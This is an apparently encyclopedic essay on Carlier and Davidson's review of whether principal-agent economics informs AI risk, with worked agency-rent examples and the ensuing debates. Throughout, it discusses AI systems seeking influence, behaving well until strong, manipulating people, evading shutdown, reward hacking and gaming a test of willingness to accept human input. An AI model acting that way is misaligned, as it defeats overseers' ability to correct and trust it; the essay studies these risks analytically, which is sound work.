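# Reception and influence of Carlier and Davidson's principal-agent analysis of AI risk

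## Hanson's challenge from economics and the review's answer

The principal-agent problem is the difficulty of getting an agent, someone who acts on your behalf, to serve your interests when theirs differ and you, the principal, cannot see everything they know or do. Shareholders have this problem with managers, and insurers have it with the drivers they cover. Economists have built a large body of models, the agency literature, to work out what contract a principal should offer and what the arrangement will cost.

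People who worry about advanced AI describe a problem that sounds similar, in which someone gives an AI system a task and the system pursues something other than what that person wanted. Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson (2020), in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, asked how similar the two problems are. After consulting several economists, they posted their review in February 2020 on LessWrong, an online forum with a long-running discussion of AI risk. They concluded that existing models largely don't address the main catastrophe scenarios, but that new models could help with the narrower question of how much wealth and influence AI agents might gain.

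A 2019 argument between Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, and Robin Hanson, an economist, prompted the review. Much of that argument depends on a quantity called agency rent.

### Agency rent

In their textbook *The Theory of Incentives I*, Laffont and Martimort (2001) trace the principal-agent problem to conflicting aims combined with information that the agent has and the principal lacks. Both are necessary. An agent that shared the principal's aims would not need watching, and a principal who saw everything could write a contract that dictated each action and punished any departure from it.

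Suppose a principal hires an agent for a project. Success is worth 200 to the principal and failure is worth nothing. If the agent makes no effort, the project succeeds with probability 0.4. Effort raises the probability to 0.8 and costs the agent the equivalent of 10. The agent's best alternative to the job is worth zero, and both sides care only about their average gain.

If the principal can see the agent's effort, the contract pays 10 for effort and nothing otherwise. The agent breaks even, and the principal keeps 0.8 × 200 − 10 = 150 on average.

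If the principal cannot see effort, pay can depend only on results. Call the bonus for success *b*. Working gives the agent 0.8*b* − 10 and idling gives 0.4*b*, so the agent will work only if 0.4*b* is at least 10. The smallest bonus that meets this condition is 25. Expected pay is then 0.8 × 25 = 20, which is 10 more than the effort costs. That extra 10 is the agency rent. Because the principal cannot fully observe the agent, the agent gains this much beyond the minimum needed to make it take the job. The principal keeps 140. In general, if effort costs *c* and raises the chance of success from *p*₀ to *p*₁, the smallest bonus is *c*/(*p*₁ − *p*₀) and the rent is *p*₀*c*/(*p*₁ − *p*₀).

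The rent here depends on limited liability, the assumption that the agent's pay cannot fall below zero. Without it, the principal could offer 15 for success and charge 10 for failure. The gap is still 25, so the agent still works, but expected pay falls to 0.8 × 15 − 0.2 × 10 = 10 and the rent disappears. Laffont and Martimort show that hidden effort alone costs the principal nothing when the agent is indifferent to risk and has enough wealth to cover the penalty.

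A principal can also lose without the agent gaining. Suppose success were worth only 40. Effort would add 16 to the project's expected value at a cost of 10, for a net gain of 6. But the principal would have to pay 20 to get that effort, so it would choose not to. Nobody would earn a rent, and the possible gain would be lost. Hanson calls losses of this general kind agency failure, and he had both rents and failures in mind when he answered Christiano.

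### Christiano's scenario and Hanson's objection

In *What failure looks like*, Christiano (2019) described a two-part failure that starts in a world already using AI widely. It is slower than the stereotyped AI catastrophe he set aside, in which one powerful and malicious system takes its creators by surprise.

The first part concerns proxies, measurable targets that stand in for what people want but can diverge from it. Trial and error works well on goals that are easy to measure. It can find the most effective way to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but not whether voting for Alice would help create the kind of society Bob wants. Machine learning widens this gap between measurable and hard-to-measure goals because it allows a search over far more strategies. Companies come to maximise profit by manipulating consumers and capturing regulators, and police forces that aim at low complaint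 numbers come to suppress complaints. For a while people notice and repair the proxies, but eventually repairing them becomes too complicated for human reasoning. People then lose their ability to steer, which Christiano called "going out with a whimper".

The second part concerns influence-seeking systems. Training searches over ways of behaving and keeps whatever scores well. A system that aims to gain influence would score well, since good performance is a sensible way to gain influence. Christiano did not know how often training would produce such systems, but thought it very plausible that it would by default. They would be hard to remove, because any test for good behaviour also rewards systems that only appear to behave well. Early on, they would make themselves useful. The "bang" could come later, perhaps during a war or a natural disaster, when many automated systems fail together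 and society is unable to recover.

Christiano remarked that in the short run these forces would look much like principal-agent problems in human institutions. Hanson (2019) took up the comparison in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* and argued that Christiano's fear did not fit what economists know about agency. Years earlier he had raised a similar objection, based on what economists know about growth, to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who feared that a small AI might suddenly improve itself and take over the world.

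Hanson began from the view that rents and failures plausibly grow in rough proportion to the activity. In the worked example, doubling the cost of effort to 20 and the value of success to 400 also doubles the bonus to 50, the rent to 20 and the principal's share to 280. If AI agents follow the same pattern, people lose more to them as they grow more capable but also gain more from them. Hanson took Christiano to be predicting instead that rents and failures would outgrow the benefits until people were catastrophically worse off than before. He knew of no support for this in the academic work.

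Hanson listed factors that economists have found make delegation harder, including hidden information and actions, noise in the link between effort and outcome, impatience, risk aversion, agents with few substitutes, and agents who can easily coordinate. But economists have "not found that smarter agents are more problematic, all else equal". They usually assume perfectly rational agents, who are in effect infinitely smart, and the resulting rents are modest.

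He also asked readers to imagine a rich twelve-year-old, perhaps a king or queen, who needs agents to manage a fortune or a kingdom. Hanson thought it far from obvious that the child would do worse on average by choosing a more capable agent, or by choosing from a more capable pool, and he suspected the opposite. He allowed that something special about AI might justify Christiano's claims, but held that the burden of argument was on those who say AI differs radically from the cases economists have studied. He added that even if the problem were severe, that would not justify trying to solve it long before anyone knew the details.

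This is a serious objection because Hanson only has to prove that the ordinary experience of delegation is the right place to start, not that AI agents are safe.

### The first answers

Christiano replied in the comments under Hanson's post. He denied having predicted that rents would make people poorer. He was mostly concerned about relative influence. Once machines produce most of what is valuable, he argued, they are likely to make the big decisions. Owning shares or land would be poor protection because property rights are not that secure, especially in space, where most of the long-run resources are. In the child monarch example, he argued that if a neighbouring king acquires much smarter advisers, the child has to rely increasingly on advisers too, and cede influence to them, to keep up.

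Christiano also disputed the reading of the models, because economists who assume an infinitely smart agent also assume an infinitely smart principal. He expected that limiting the reasoning of both would produce costs like those of unequal information, since a principal who cannot work something out is in much the same position as one who was never told it.

Hanson did not change his view. He said the essay describes machines that seem to help people while manipulating them, which is an agency problem, and that the fear of being outpaced in wealth is a much older fear. He argued that only certain kinds of information cause agency problems, such as information about the agent's ability and effort, and he saw no reason for smarter agents to have much more of it. He added that models with limited principals and fully rational agents do exist and do not show huge extra rents. In his view, anyone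 who believes that a gap in intelligence creates large agency problems should produce a model in which it does.

Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher, questioned whether the standard model could show a catastrophe at all. A rational principal always does at least as well as it would by ceding no control. In the worked example, the principal can offer no bonus and still collect 80 on average, so it would never knowingly choose a contract that leaves it with less. The model's assumptions therefore rule out disaster. Shah thought it was more natural to represent AI with a principal less rational than the agent, and guessed that the economists' results also depended on laws and norms that constrain both sides. Hanson answered that the models usually contain no norms or laws. Another commenter pointed out that a modeller can leave laws out of the equations and still need them for the results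 to hold in the real world. The dispute was still open the following January, when Shah (2020) surveyed the field in *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review*. One critique was that such losses are bounded, and several others disagreed.

Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, gave historical examples of rulers betrayed by their agents. *And the AI would have got away with it too, if...* (Armstrong, 2019) cites Edward V of England, whose "protector" Richard III deposed him and then probably had him killed; the Guangxu Emperor of China, whom the regent Cixi put under house arrest; and Athitayawong of Ayutthaya, a ten-year-old king whose chief administrator deposed him after 36 days. Advisers have overthrown adult rulers too. Armstrong argued that economists rarely study such betrayals because they look at settings where institutions are strong enough to punish the worst behaviour. Hanson's argument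 then depends on institutions or rivals being able to restrain powerful AI agents, and Armstrong did not think anyone could count on that.

The examples show that delegation can end in ruin, but not that a wider gap in ability makes ruin more likely. A commenter on Armstrong's post noted that showing this would require knowing whether child rulers lost their thrones more often than adult ones. Armstrong replied that he had used children mainly because Hanson had. The criticism does not affect his point about institutions, because that point concerns what the economists left out of their sample.

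### Where the losses fall

Carlier and Davidson read Hanson as saying that the agency literature is strong evidence against very high rents, a reading Hanson later rejected. They then asked Christiano whether his scenario needs such rents, and he said it does not. In his scenario, AI systems collect rents and grow rich, and people may grow richer too, but this is still a problem because "we care about our fraction of influence over the future". He compared this to the rise of China, which makes Americans better off in absolute terms unless it leads to conflict.

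Carlier and Davidson built their reply to Hanson on this answer. Proxies and influence-seeking are two ways an AI agent's aims could diverge from its users' aims. When aims diverge and monitoring is imperfect, the agent could earn some rent. Carlier and Davidson first wrote that it *will*, but softened the claim after a comment from Wei Dai. The scenario doesn't require rents to be larger than usual, because they add up over time until AI systems have more influence over the future than people do. The large losses come later, when the systems use what they have gained, possibly in violent conflict.

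Those later losses occur outside the delegated work. If an employee spends her wages on a gun and shoots her employer, economists would not count the harm as agency rent. The models cover how much an agent can extract while doing the job, not what it does with the proceeds. Modest rents are therefore compatible with everything Christiano feared.

Carlier and Davidson conceded that Hanson's reading was reasonable, given the original post's wording. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher who commented on their draft, seems to have read the post the same way. He objected that since the industrial revolution people have relied on more and more proxies, and optimised them harder, while life has kept improving.

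The argument shows that Christiano's scenario does not conflict with economics, but it does not support the scenario. Rents also remain important. Christiano and Hanson agreed that rents are what could make AI systems rich, rather than their owners. If AI agents can extract almost no rents, they probably will not gain much influence this way.

### Accidents and unawareness

Carlier and Davidson then turned to the older scenario associated with Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*. Garfinkel calls this class of risk "accidents". In this scenario, a single system becomes far more capable than any other and pursues a simple goal set by its designers in a way they never intended, with results that could derail civilisation. The harm occurs while the agent is doing its assigned task, so the argument Carlier and Davidson had used for Christiano's scenario does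 not apply. On their account, this scenario does imply very high agency rents.

This kind of accident depends on unawareness, a principal's failure to conceive of some action the agent could take, rather than on uncertainty about whether the agent will take it. In the vast majority of agency models, the principal knows every action open to the agent. Economists who build such models therefore assume that this kind of accident cannot happen, so the modest rents in their models are no evidence that it will not.

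Daniel Garrett, a microeconomist, told Carlier and Davidson that the missing case is easy to write down. Suppose someone rewards an AI for cutting carbon dioxide, thinking that carbon sequestration is the only way to do it. If a chemical reaction would also cut carbon dioxide but indirectly kill everyone, the contract rewards the AI for causing that reaction too. Garrett suspected that economists give such models little attention because the conclusion is so immediate.

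Suppose the agent in the worked example has a third option, which guarantees success at no cost to itself but does 1,000 worth of damage that the principal has never imagined. The contract still offers 25 for success, so the agent gains 25 by the harmful route and only 10 by honest effort. It takes the harmful route, and the principal ends up 825 worse off. When Carlier and Davidson called rents in this scenario very high, they were using "rent" for the principal's loss, which in a case like this is far larger than the agent's gain.

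Carlier and Davidson doubted that economists could learn more by adding unawareness to their models. In the small literature that does so, they found a model of an employer who does not know that a worker can boost short-run performance at the expense of later profits. The worker does so and the employer suffers, but this result is obvious from the assumptions. The actual disagreement is over whether designers will overlook a catastrophic action. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI scientist, thinks simple terms in the objective would prevent harmful behaviour, and an agency model cannot show whether his list of terms is complete. A modeller would also have to guess what actions a superintelligent system might have available, because nobody knows.

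### Five general difficulties

Beyond these two scenarios, Carlier and Davidson listed five obstacles to applying the agency literature to AI, from the most serious to the least.

1. **Weak principals are rare in the models.** Most AI scenarios involve a capability gap, a difference in reasoning ability with the agent ahead. After what they called extensive searching, and conversations with several contract theorists, Carlier and Davidson found only two papers with a principal less rational than the agent. Takuro Yamashita, a microeconomist, told them that nothing prevents economists from writing such models, but the questions they usually ask do not call for them. A typical question is how a sophisticated firm exploits a customer's mistakes, which puts the weaker reasoner on the other side.

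2. **The models are brittle.** Each describes a specific relationship in a highly structured setting, and small changes in the assumptions can overturn the result. Carlier and Davidson quoted a standard textbook, *Contract Theory*, to the effect that very few general results exist about the best contract. They therefore expected no general answer to how large AI agents' rents will be.

3. **Rent is too narrow a measure.** People care about many outcomes that are not rents, so a bad outcome does not imply a high rent.

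4. **The models assume contract enforceability.** Courts or other institutions make both sides keep the agreement. Laffont and Martimort are open about this and posit a benevolent court that can impose penalties. Carlier and Davidson accepted Armstrong's worry for cases in which AI quickly outgrows human institutions. They thought enforcement plausible while AIs are about as smart as people, or where powerful AIs do the enforcing. They also argued that people who found they could not enforce contracts with AIs would promptly stop using them. Models of self-enforcing contracts, which both sides keep because they want to deal with each other again, seemed unlikely to help, since an AI that the police and the army cannot restrain would have little reason to want the next deal.

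5. **The agents in the models work for pay.** AIs probably will not. Carlier and Davidson thought this mattered little, because computing power or any other resource of use to the AI could stand in for the wage. Some economists do study delegation without wages, by asking which actions a principal should forbid. For AI that amounts to confining the system, and those models take it for granted that the confinement works.

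Hanson relied on the size of the agency literature, citing 234,000 papers in Google Scholar that mention the keyword. If only two of the papers Carlier and Davidson could find have the feature that makes AI worrying, the size of the literature is little evidence about that feature's effects. But two papers are also weak evidence that the feature makes agents more dangerous, and Carlier and Davidson did not claim that it does.

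### The proposal to model AI agents' rents

Carlier and Davidson did think economists could say something useful about the size of rents, which depends on what the agent knows and the principal does not, the kind of task, how accurately the principal can judge the results, and how much competition the agent faces. Some of these factors point towards higher rents for AI. Biais and Landier (2013), in *The (ir)resistible rise of agency rents*, study agents who can choose more or less opaque technologies, and argue that complex and opaque tasks are harder to monitor and so leave the agent with more. If AI agents take on work that people find harder to check, their rents should rise. If idle agents in the worked example succeed with probability 0.6 instead of 0.4, success is weaker evidence of effort, so the bonus needed doubles to 50 and the rent triples to 30. The principal is left with 120,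 the same amount it would get from an idle agent who was paid nothing.

Competition could instead lower agents' rents. Copying an AI is much easier than training another skilled worker, and a principal who can auction a job among several otherwise identical agents can pick the one that demands the smallest rent. Which effect would be larger is an open question, and Carlier and Davidson knew of no work on rent extraction by AI agents. They thought the question was tractable and that its answer should matter in a wide range of futures, except perhaps extreme ones like Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's.

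Anyone studying the problem would first have to decide what it means for an AI system to earn and keep a rent. A human worker can take a rent as higher wages or free time. An AI system might hold money or run on extra hardware, but a system that people switch off after each task has no obvious way to keep anything. AI systems will also have owners, at least at first. Hanson observed that most of what slaves earned above subsistence went to their owners, and Carlier and Davidson suggested looking at the historical cases in which slaves did earn rents.

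## Objections in the comments and the authors' replies

*What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* has 29 comments on LessWrong. The commenters argued about where rents come from, what it would mean to hold an AI to a contract, and how much anyone can conclude from models that economists have not written. Few disputed that Christiano's scenario is compatible with economists' models. Carlier answered many of the commenters under the username apc, and LessWrong collects those answers in *All of apc's Comments + Replies*.

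### Whether competition removes the rent

Carlier and Davidson originally wrote that agents *will* get some rents when interests diverge and monitoring is imperfect. Wei Dai, a long-standing contributor to the forum, asked for a source. He also asked why agents would not underbid each other until no rent was left if competition between them lowers rents, as Carlier and Davidson maintain. Dai had found a lecture with a model in which interests diverge and monitoring is imperfect, but the agent earns no rent because the principal makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer. Dai added that if agents earn rents only where competition is weak, "monopoly rent" would be a better name, and AIs seemingly would not earn it.

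Carlier conceded the wording and changed "will" to "could", but still found it very plausible that AI agents would extract rents, because removing rents entirely would take something close to perfect competition, and real markets almost never meet its conditions. Dai replied that this still did not identify a model in which imperfect monitoring, rather than a shortage of competitors, produces the rent. Carlier then explained that a principal with perfect monitoring could punish shirking, and that a principal who knew the agent's costs could keep the whole surplus. That explains why full information removes rents, but Dai had asked why competition does not remove them when information is incomplete.

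The worked example, in which effort costs 10 and doubles the chance of success to 0.8, is the kind of model Dai wanted. The smallest bonus that induces effort is 25, which leaves the agent a rent of 10. If a hundred identical agents compete for the job, one might offer to do it for a bonus of 20. That agent would then idle, because working would be worth 0.8 × 20 − 10 = 6 and idling 0.4 × 20 = 8. The principal would keep 0.4 × (200 − 20) = 72, compared with 140 from paying 25, and would turn the offer down. Every bid below 25 fails for the same reason. Agents without the job may promise to work hard for less, but the principal has no reason to believe them.

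Carl Shapiro and Joseph Stiglitz used similar reasoning in 1984 to explain unemployment. They argued that employers who cannot watch workers closely pay enough to make losing the job costly. These employers do not hire jobless applicants for less, because at a lower wage the applicants would shirk.

Competition removes the rent if agents can pay for the job. Suppose an agent pays 10 in advance and then faces the same bonus of 25. It still prefers working to idling, because the fee is not refunded either way. If it works, it receives 20 on average, which just covers the fee and the 10 it spends on effort, so rival bidders would drive the fee up to 10 but no higher. The principal keeps 150, as much as if it could see the effort. This is the penalty contract from the original example with the penalty collected early, since the agent ends up 15 ahead after a success and 10 behind after a failure,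 before counting effort.

The rent therefore comes from limited liability combined with hidden effort, and competition among many agents is not enough to remove it. Laffont and Martimort's analysis also covers agents that have some wealth but can't pay the whole fee. An agent that can afford to lose *w* keeps a rent of *p*₀*c*/(*p*₁ − *p*₀) − *w*, so one with savings of 4 would keep 6. Dai was right that "will" was too strong, and a model that lets the agent's pay fall below zero could easily have no rent. A principal who makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer can charge the full fee to a single agent that is able to pay it, so removing rents does not always require the near-perfect competition that Carlier thought necessary.

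Dai's intuition does hold when the agent's costs are hidden. Suppose the principal can see effort but does not know whether it costs the agent 6 or 10. To be sure of hiring a lone agent, the principal must offer 10, which gives an agent whose cost is 6 a rent of 4. If two agents with a cost of 6 bid for the job, they push the price down to 6 and the rent disappears. Copies of a single AI system would presumably have the same costs, so bidding should remove most rents of this kind unless the copies coordinate.

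The same distinction helps with a question from the commenter MichaelA. Davidson had written that competition between firms would eliminate monopoly rents, whereas competition between workers would eliminate agency rents. MichaelA asked whether that was the only difference, since one could also describe a firm as its customers' agent. In the worked example, an irreplaceable agent whose effort is visible could demand nearly all of the 160 that the project yields on average. One equally good rival would end that, but the rent of 10 for hidden effort would remain however many rivals there were.

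Up-front payment also matters for Christiano's scenario, in which modest rents add up over time. An agent that has saved one rent of 10 can afford the fee for its next job. If the principal charges that fee, the agent's wealth stops growing on average. Rents from hidden effort would then shrink as agents grew richer, unless agents concealed their savings or principals could not charge them. A company that hires out an AI system could pay the fee itself, which would protect the customer, but the company would still have to motivate its own system.

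Whether an AI system can save anything depends on how people build it. One commenter found the prospect of new models the most exciting part of the review, and Carlier replied that such work should start from concrete traits of AI systems. Carlier guessed that systems that earn rents might be the single-minded maximisers Bostrom described, and that those that earn none might resemble Eric Drexler's "comprehensive AI services", in which advanced AI is a collection of systems that each perform limited tasks.

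### What it means to bind an AI

Armstrong had objected that agency models assume someone can enforce the contract. Daniel Filan, an AI alignment researcher, thought this took the word "contract" too literally. When he applied the models to AI, he used "contract" as a metaphor for the motivations that people give the system. No court has to enforce such a contract, because a system usually has reason to keep its goal, which it is less likely to achieve if it stops pursuing it. Filan took this idea from Steve Omohundro, who argued that AIs with very different goals would share certain basic drives.

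Filan saw two complications. First, bargaining can give an agent a reason to change what it wants. For example, someone might refuse to work with an agent until it stops wanting to steal belongings they cannot guard. Second, if the contract is the system's entire program, people may not understand it, and the system may want to rewrite it to become smarter.

Carlier had understood Armstrong to mean legal contracts, and replied that both ideas have a place in an agency model, motivations in the agent's utility function (the formula that represents what it wants) and enforceability among the background assumptions. Carlier agreed that enforceability was not a decisive objection to using the models and said the review should have made this clearer. Asked why people would not draw up legal contracts with AIs, Filan answered that nobody could enforce them in the really bad cases they were meant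 to prevent, and that people already delegate to computers by writing software.

Filan's reading avoids the need for a court, but it leaves a harder problem. In an ordinary agency model, the principal takes the agent's wants as given and chooses the pay. If people could also choose what the agent wants, and chose correctly, there would be no conflict of interest left to model. Reliable enforcement does not help them if they choose badly. In the earlier example of unawareness, the agent does 1,000 worth of damage because it can count on the promised 25 for success.

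Another commenter objected to Carlier and Davidson's claim, which they credited to Garfinkel, that people would promptly stop using AIs they could not hold to contracts. The commenter found the claim plausible but thought it assumed part of what was in dispute. People can learn that contracts are failing only if the failures come early and are small enough to survive. They would get no such warning from a system that gained overwhelming power suddenly, or from one that behaved well until it was strong enough to stop behaving well. In the first part of Christiano's scenario, people may be growing richer and see no reason to give anything up. They might even know that they cannot enforce their contracts but carry on because the benefits outweigh the losses, until a rare disaster or competition with others made that choice catastrophic.

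Neither author replied to this objection, and it is a strong one. A principal in the worked example who could enforce nothing would still collect an average of 80 from an idle agent and nothing without an agent, so they would have good reason to continue. The commenter did grant that trial and error gives some reason to expect enforceable contracts wherever people use AIs, which is about as much as the argument supports.

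### Hanson's reply

Carlier and Davidson wrote in their review that Hanson believed the agency literature provides "strong evidence" against very high rents. Hanson replied "I didn't say that" and quoted *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, where he had placed the burden of argument on those who think AI is radically different from the cases in the literature. He is right about his own words, and the distinction matters because he would have to defend a claim of strong evidence, whereas assigning the burden lets him wait for the other side's argument.

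Hanson's correction helps his case less than it might seem. The burden of proof falls where he put it only if economists have studied cases similar enough to AI to set an expectation. If they have hardly studied principals who reason less well than their agents, that counts against both the claim he made and the one he disowned.

He also complained more generally that thousands of critics say economic theory cannot be trusted because its assumptions are unproven and its conclusions are sensitive to them, when the same could be said of any theory in any field. Another commenter replied that the criticism does not apply equally to every field, since physicists can send a probe to a planet millions of miles away, whereas getting a practical result out of economics is largely guesswork.

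Carlier took a more moderate position, writing that the review did not dismiss economic theory, since it recommends building new models of AI agents' rents. Carlier said the review's point was that the existing models describe different situations, are brittle, and are uninformative about things outside their scope. Hanson replied that "brittle" and "limited" were exactly the generic complaints he had in mind.

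He is partly right about brittleness. In the worked example, the rent triples if idle agents succeed with probability 0.6 and vanishes if agents can pay 10 in advance. That should discourage anyone from predicting that AI agents' rents will be either modest or large, and the same caution applies to the new models that Carlier and Davidson hoped for. The complaint that models are limited is more specific when the critic can name a missing feature and that feature is the one in dispute. For example, a model that assumes the principal reasons as well as the agent does cannot show what happens when the principal reasons worse, even if it explains managers' pay well.

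The most substantial exchange concerned unawareness. In comments collected on the Alignment Forum page *All of RobinHanson's Comments + Replies*, Hanson argued that economists build agency models to explain real relationships, which contain plenty of unawareness. If models without it failed to explain a large share of real problems, economists would have an opening to write models that include it. He concluded that anyone who thinks the existing models miss the danger from AI must believe either that unawareness will be of a different type or scale with AI than among people, or that models of unawareness would be a real contribution to economics. He thought those who held the second view had a mild burden to produce such models.

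Carlier replied that economists can write these models but learn little from them, because the conclusions follow almost immediately from the assumptions. The economists Carlier had consulted held this view, though Carlier acknowledged that a larger group might have disagreed more. Hanson pointed out that conclusions also follow directly from supply and demand, a model economists find useful. According to another reply in the thread, Bostrom and Yudkowsky's scenario does involve unawareness on a very different scale from ordinary cases, and this departure from past experience counts against it, but the departure follows fairly naturally from a sudden and massive gap in intelligence.

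Hanson's point about simple models holds up in the worked example, where a very simple model gives practical advice. Suppose the principal thinks there is a probability *q* that the agent has some ruinous option, without knowing what it is. With a bonus of 25, the principal gets 140 on average if there is no such option and loses 825 if there is. With no bonus, the agent gains nothing from success, and if it idles, the principal gets 80. Offering the bonus makes sense only if 140(1 − *q*) − 825*q* is more than 80, which requires *q* to be below about 6%. A principal who is seriously worried about unforeseen actions should therefore weaken the agent's incentives, even though this reduces effort.

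Carlier and Davidson described a similar case in a footnote, where the principal knows that the agent might do something catastrophic and unanticipated. They suspected that under enough competitive pressure, perhaps in wartime, principals would take the risk even if humanity as a whole was worse off. The same can happen in the example if most of the damage falls on other people. If the principal bears only 100 of the 1,000, the harmful route leaves it with 75 instead of a loss of 825, and the bonus is worth offering at any *q* up to about 92%. Carlier and Davidson thought this problem belonged more to public economics, which studies harm to third parties, than to agency theory. The problem is another reason to doubt that people would stop using AIs they could not control.

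A modeller has to assume the value of *q*, because this arithmetic does not determine it. This was part of Carlier and Davidson's case against unawareness models. Hanson's comparison with supply and demand does not answer this objection, because economists can estimate demand from past sales but have no comparable record of what superintelligent systems can do.

### The search for models with a weaker principal

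LessWrong's moderators curated the review, meaning they chose to feature it on the site. The writer of the curation notice praised Carlier and Davidson for examining an established literature and checking their conclusions with experts, but was concerned about their method. Many of their conclusions rest on not having found certain papers, yet they wrote only that they had done "extensive searching" and consulted specialists. The writer wanted them to describe the search as systematic reviews do, so that readers could repeat it and see what it might have missed.

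Some of the missing detail appears in an earlier discussion. In November 2019 Asya Bergal of AI Impacts, a research group, posted an interview with Hanson, *Robin Hanson on the futurist focus on AI*. Hanson had claimed that there are models with a limited principal and a perfectly rational agent, and that they do not show huge extra rents. A reader found this counterintuitive and asked him in the comments what the models assumed.

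Hanson replied with a link to a Google Scholar search for "principal agent". The reader said this did not answer the question, and that they had already looked through the five survey papers cited in Hanson's original post without success. Hanson then added "bounded rationality" to the search terms and linked three papers. According to the reader, each paper paired a limited agent with a perfectly rational principal or limited both sides equally. When another commenter reported the same difficulty, Hanson said most models have a fully rational agent, but that he was not sure what "principal is very limited" meant.

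Carlier joined that discussion as apc before publishing the review, reporting the same trouble finding relevant papers and listing the nearest matches. One, *Optimal Delegation and Limited Awareness*, is relevant if knowing more facts about the world counts as being more capable. Others cover contracts between people with limited reasoning but have no principal and agent in the usual sense. In some papers the two sides start from different beliefs, but the agent typically holds the false one. Carlier had asked a few economists, who could suggest nothing new, and admitted that the literature review was probably not "totally thorough".

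By February 2020 Carlier and Davidson had found two papers with a principal less rational than the agent. They named one, *Moral Hazard With Unawareness*, which presents a model where either side's reasoning can be the more limited. The count of two deserves little trust because nobody outside the project can check how they reached it. The claim that such models are rare has better support, since it is backed by a survey that does not depend on their search. The survey, which they quoted, covers behavioural contract theory, the branch of the field that draws on psychology, and reports that researchers almost always give the agent the psychological limits and keep the principal fully rational. Hanson's failure to produce an example when asked is also some evidence, although he may not have looked very hard.

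How rare the models are also depends on what counts as a weaker principal. Christiano had suggested that economists would usually represent a difference in reasoning as a difference in information. On that view, much of the agency literature already includes a capability gap, because the agent knows things that the principal does not. But the principal in those models still understands what it does not know and designs the best contract for its situation. Carlier and Davidson found almost no models of a weaker principal who cannot work out the consequences of its own contract.

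Historical cases could provide evidence as well as models. Hanson had advised Carlier and Davidson to compare strange future situations with similarly strange past ones, and they proposed studying military security, where guards have assassinated the national leaders they were supposed to protect. Carlier and Davidson thought such cases were closer to many AI risk scenarios than the usual economic setting is, and wanted to know what made betrayal more likely and how people had guarded against it.

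## The review beside "Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment"

In most of the models that Carlier and Davidson examined, the principal knows every action open to the agent and writes the best contract for the situation. Another branch of economics starts with contracts that leave things out. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist, and Gillian Hadfield, a professor of law and economics, applied this branch to the design of AI systems in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), two years before the review. Their paper appeared in 2019 in the proceedings of a conference on AI, ethics and society. Carlier and Davidson do not name it in their review.

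### Rewards as incomplete contracts

A designer who trains an AI system by reinforcement learning specifies a reward function, a rule that gives a value to each action in each situation. The system learns to behave in ways that score well. OpenAI once rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing video game, and it learned to score highly by circling the targets without finishing the race.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare the reward function to a contract. An ideal contract would set the agent's reward for every action in every state of the world, and courts or other people would enforce it. In practice people routinely cannot write one. Even a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 is an incomplete contract, an agreement that does not say what should happen in every circumstance that may arise. It doesn't mention a hurricane that destroys the crop, or peas that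 arrive rotten. Designers leave gaps in rewards for similar reasons:

| Why contracts have gaps | Why reward functions have gaps |
|---|---|
| Nobody thought of the circumstance | Nobody thought of the circumstance, so the system causes unwanted side effects |
| Working out and drafting the term costs too much | Engineering the reward costs too much |
| A court could not observe or verify what happened | No known technique lets a system learn the right reward |
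| The parties plan to renegotiate when they know more | The designers plan to revise the reward when they know more |
| The parties expect a court to fill the gap | The designers expect a third party to fill the gap |
| One side gains by keeping quiet | Designers hide data from a system to improve its learning, or an advanced system withholds information to keep its current reward |

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". They want designers to accept that a reward will have gaps and look for the best one they can write, much as economists look for the best incomplete contract.

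"Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment" addresses an apparent flaw in comparing AI systems to workers. A worker has her own wants, whereas a designer chooses an AI system's goal, so in principle the designer and the system share that goal. But when the written reward differs from what people want, the system can score better by doing things that leave them worse off. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call such a system weakly strategic. A strongly strategic system would also act to protect its reward, for example by manipulating people or evading shutdown.

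### Remedies from economics

One remedy applies when an agent has several tasks and the principal can measure only some of them. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom gave the example of a teacher who neglects creative problem-solving because their pay depends on test scores. Suppose a teacher on a fixed salary spends five hours on test preparation, which the school values at 1 per hour, and five on creative work, which it values at 2 per hour, for a total of 15. A bonus for test scores might persuade the teacher to work three more hours but spend all thirteen on test preparation. The total value to the school would then fall to 13, even before subtracting the bonus.

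Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply this to self-driving cars. A designer can easily reward a fast journey but not the give-and-take that keeps traffic moving, so it may be better to reward speed less than the designer could. A commenter on *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* made the related suggestion that work on Goodhart's law (the tendency of a measure to become less useful once people aim at it) captures the problem of powerful agents and missed consequences better than agency models do.

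Another remedy is to assign property rights, which determine who decides matters the contract doesn't cover. Economists have shown that joint profit can be highest when the party whose uncontracted decisions matter more holds that authority. Sometimes it is best to sell the firm to the agent. In the earlier worked example, an agent with enough money could pay 150 for the project and keep the 200 from any success. Effort would then raise the agent's expected revenue by 80 at a cost of 10, so the agent would work without supervision.

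For an AI system, selling the firm means giving it the reward an owner would have. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that a system that tags photographs on a social network might also be rewarded for the network's size, its advertising revenue and the absence of bad publicity. Google's software had tagged Black people as gorillas, which probably hurt the company on all these measures. The idea would help with mistakes that hurt the owner, but the owner's returns are also a proxy for what people value. Christiano's scenario includes companies that raise profits by manipulating consumers, and a system rewarded for advertising revenue would have a reason to manipulate them too. The full equivalent of selling the firm would be to give the system people's true values, which Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield acknowledge is already the central difficulty of alignment.

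Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's suggestions for strongly strategic systems are more speculative. One draws on Michael Spence's model of education, in which a qualification shows that a job applicant is able because less able applicants find it harder to get. A system loses more by letting a person override its decisions if its aims are further from that person's, so willingness to ask for human input might be a sign of alignment. They note that a misaligned system could defeat a simple version of this test by asking often about decisions where it has little to lose and acting alone on the rest.

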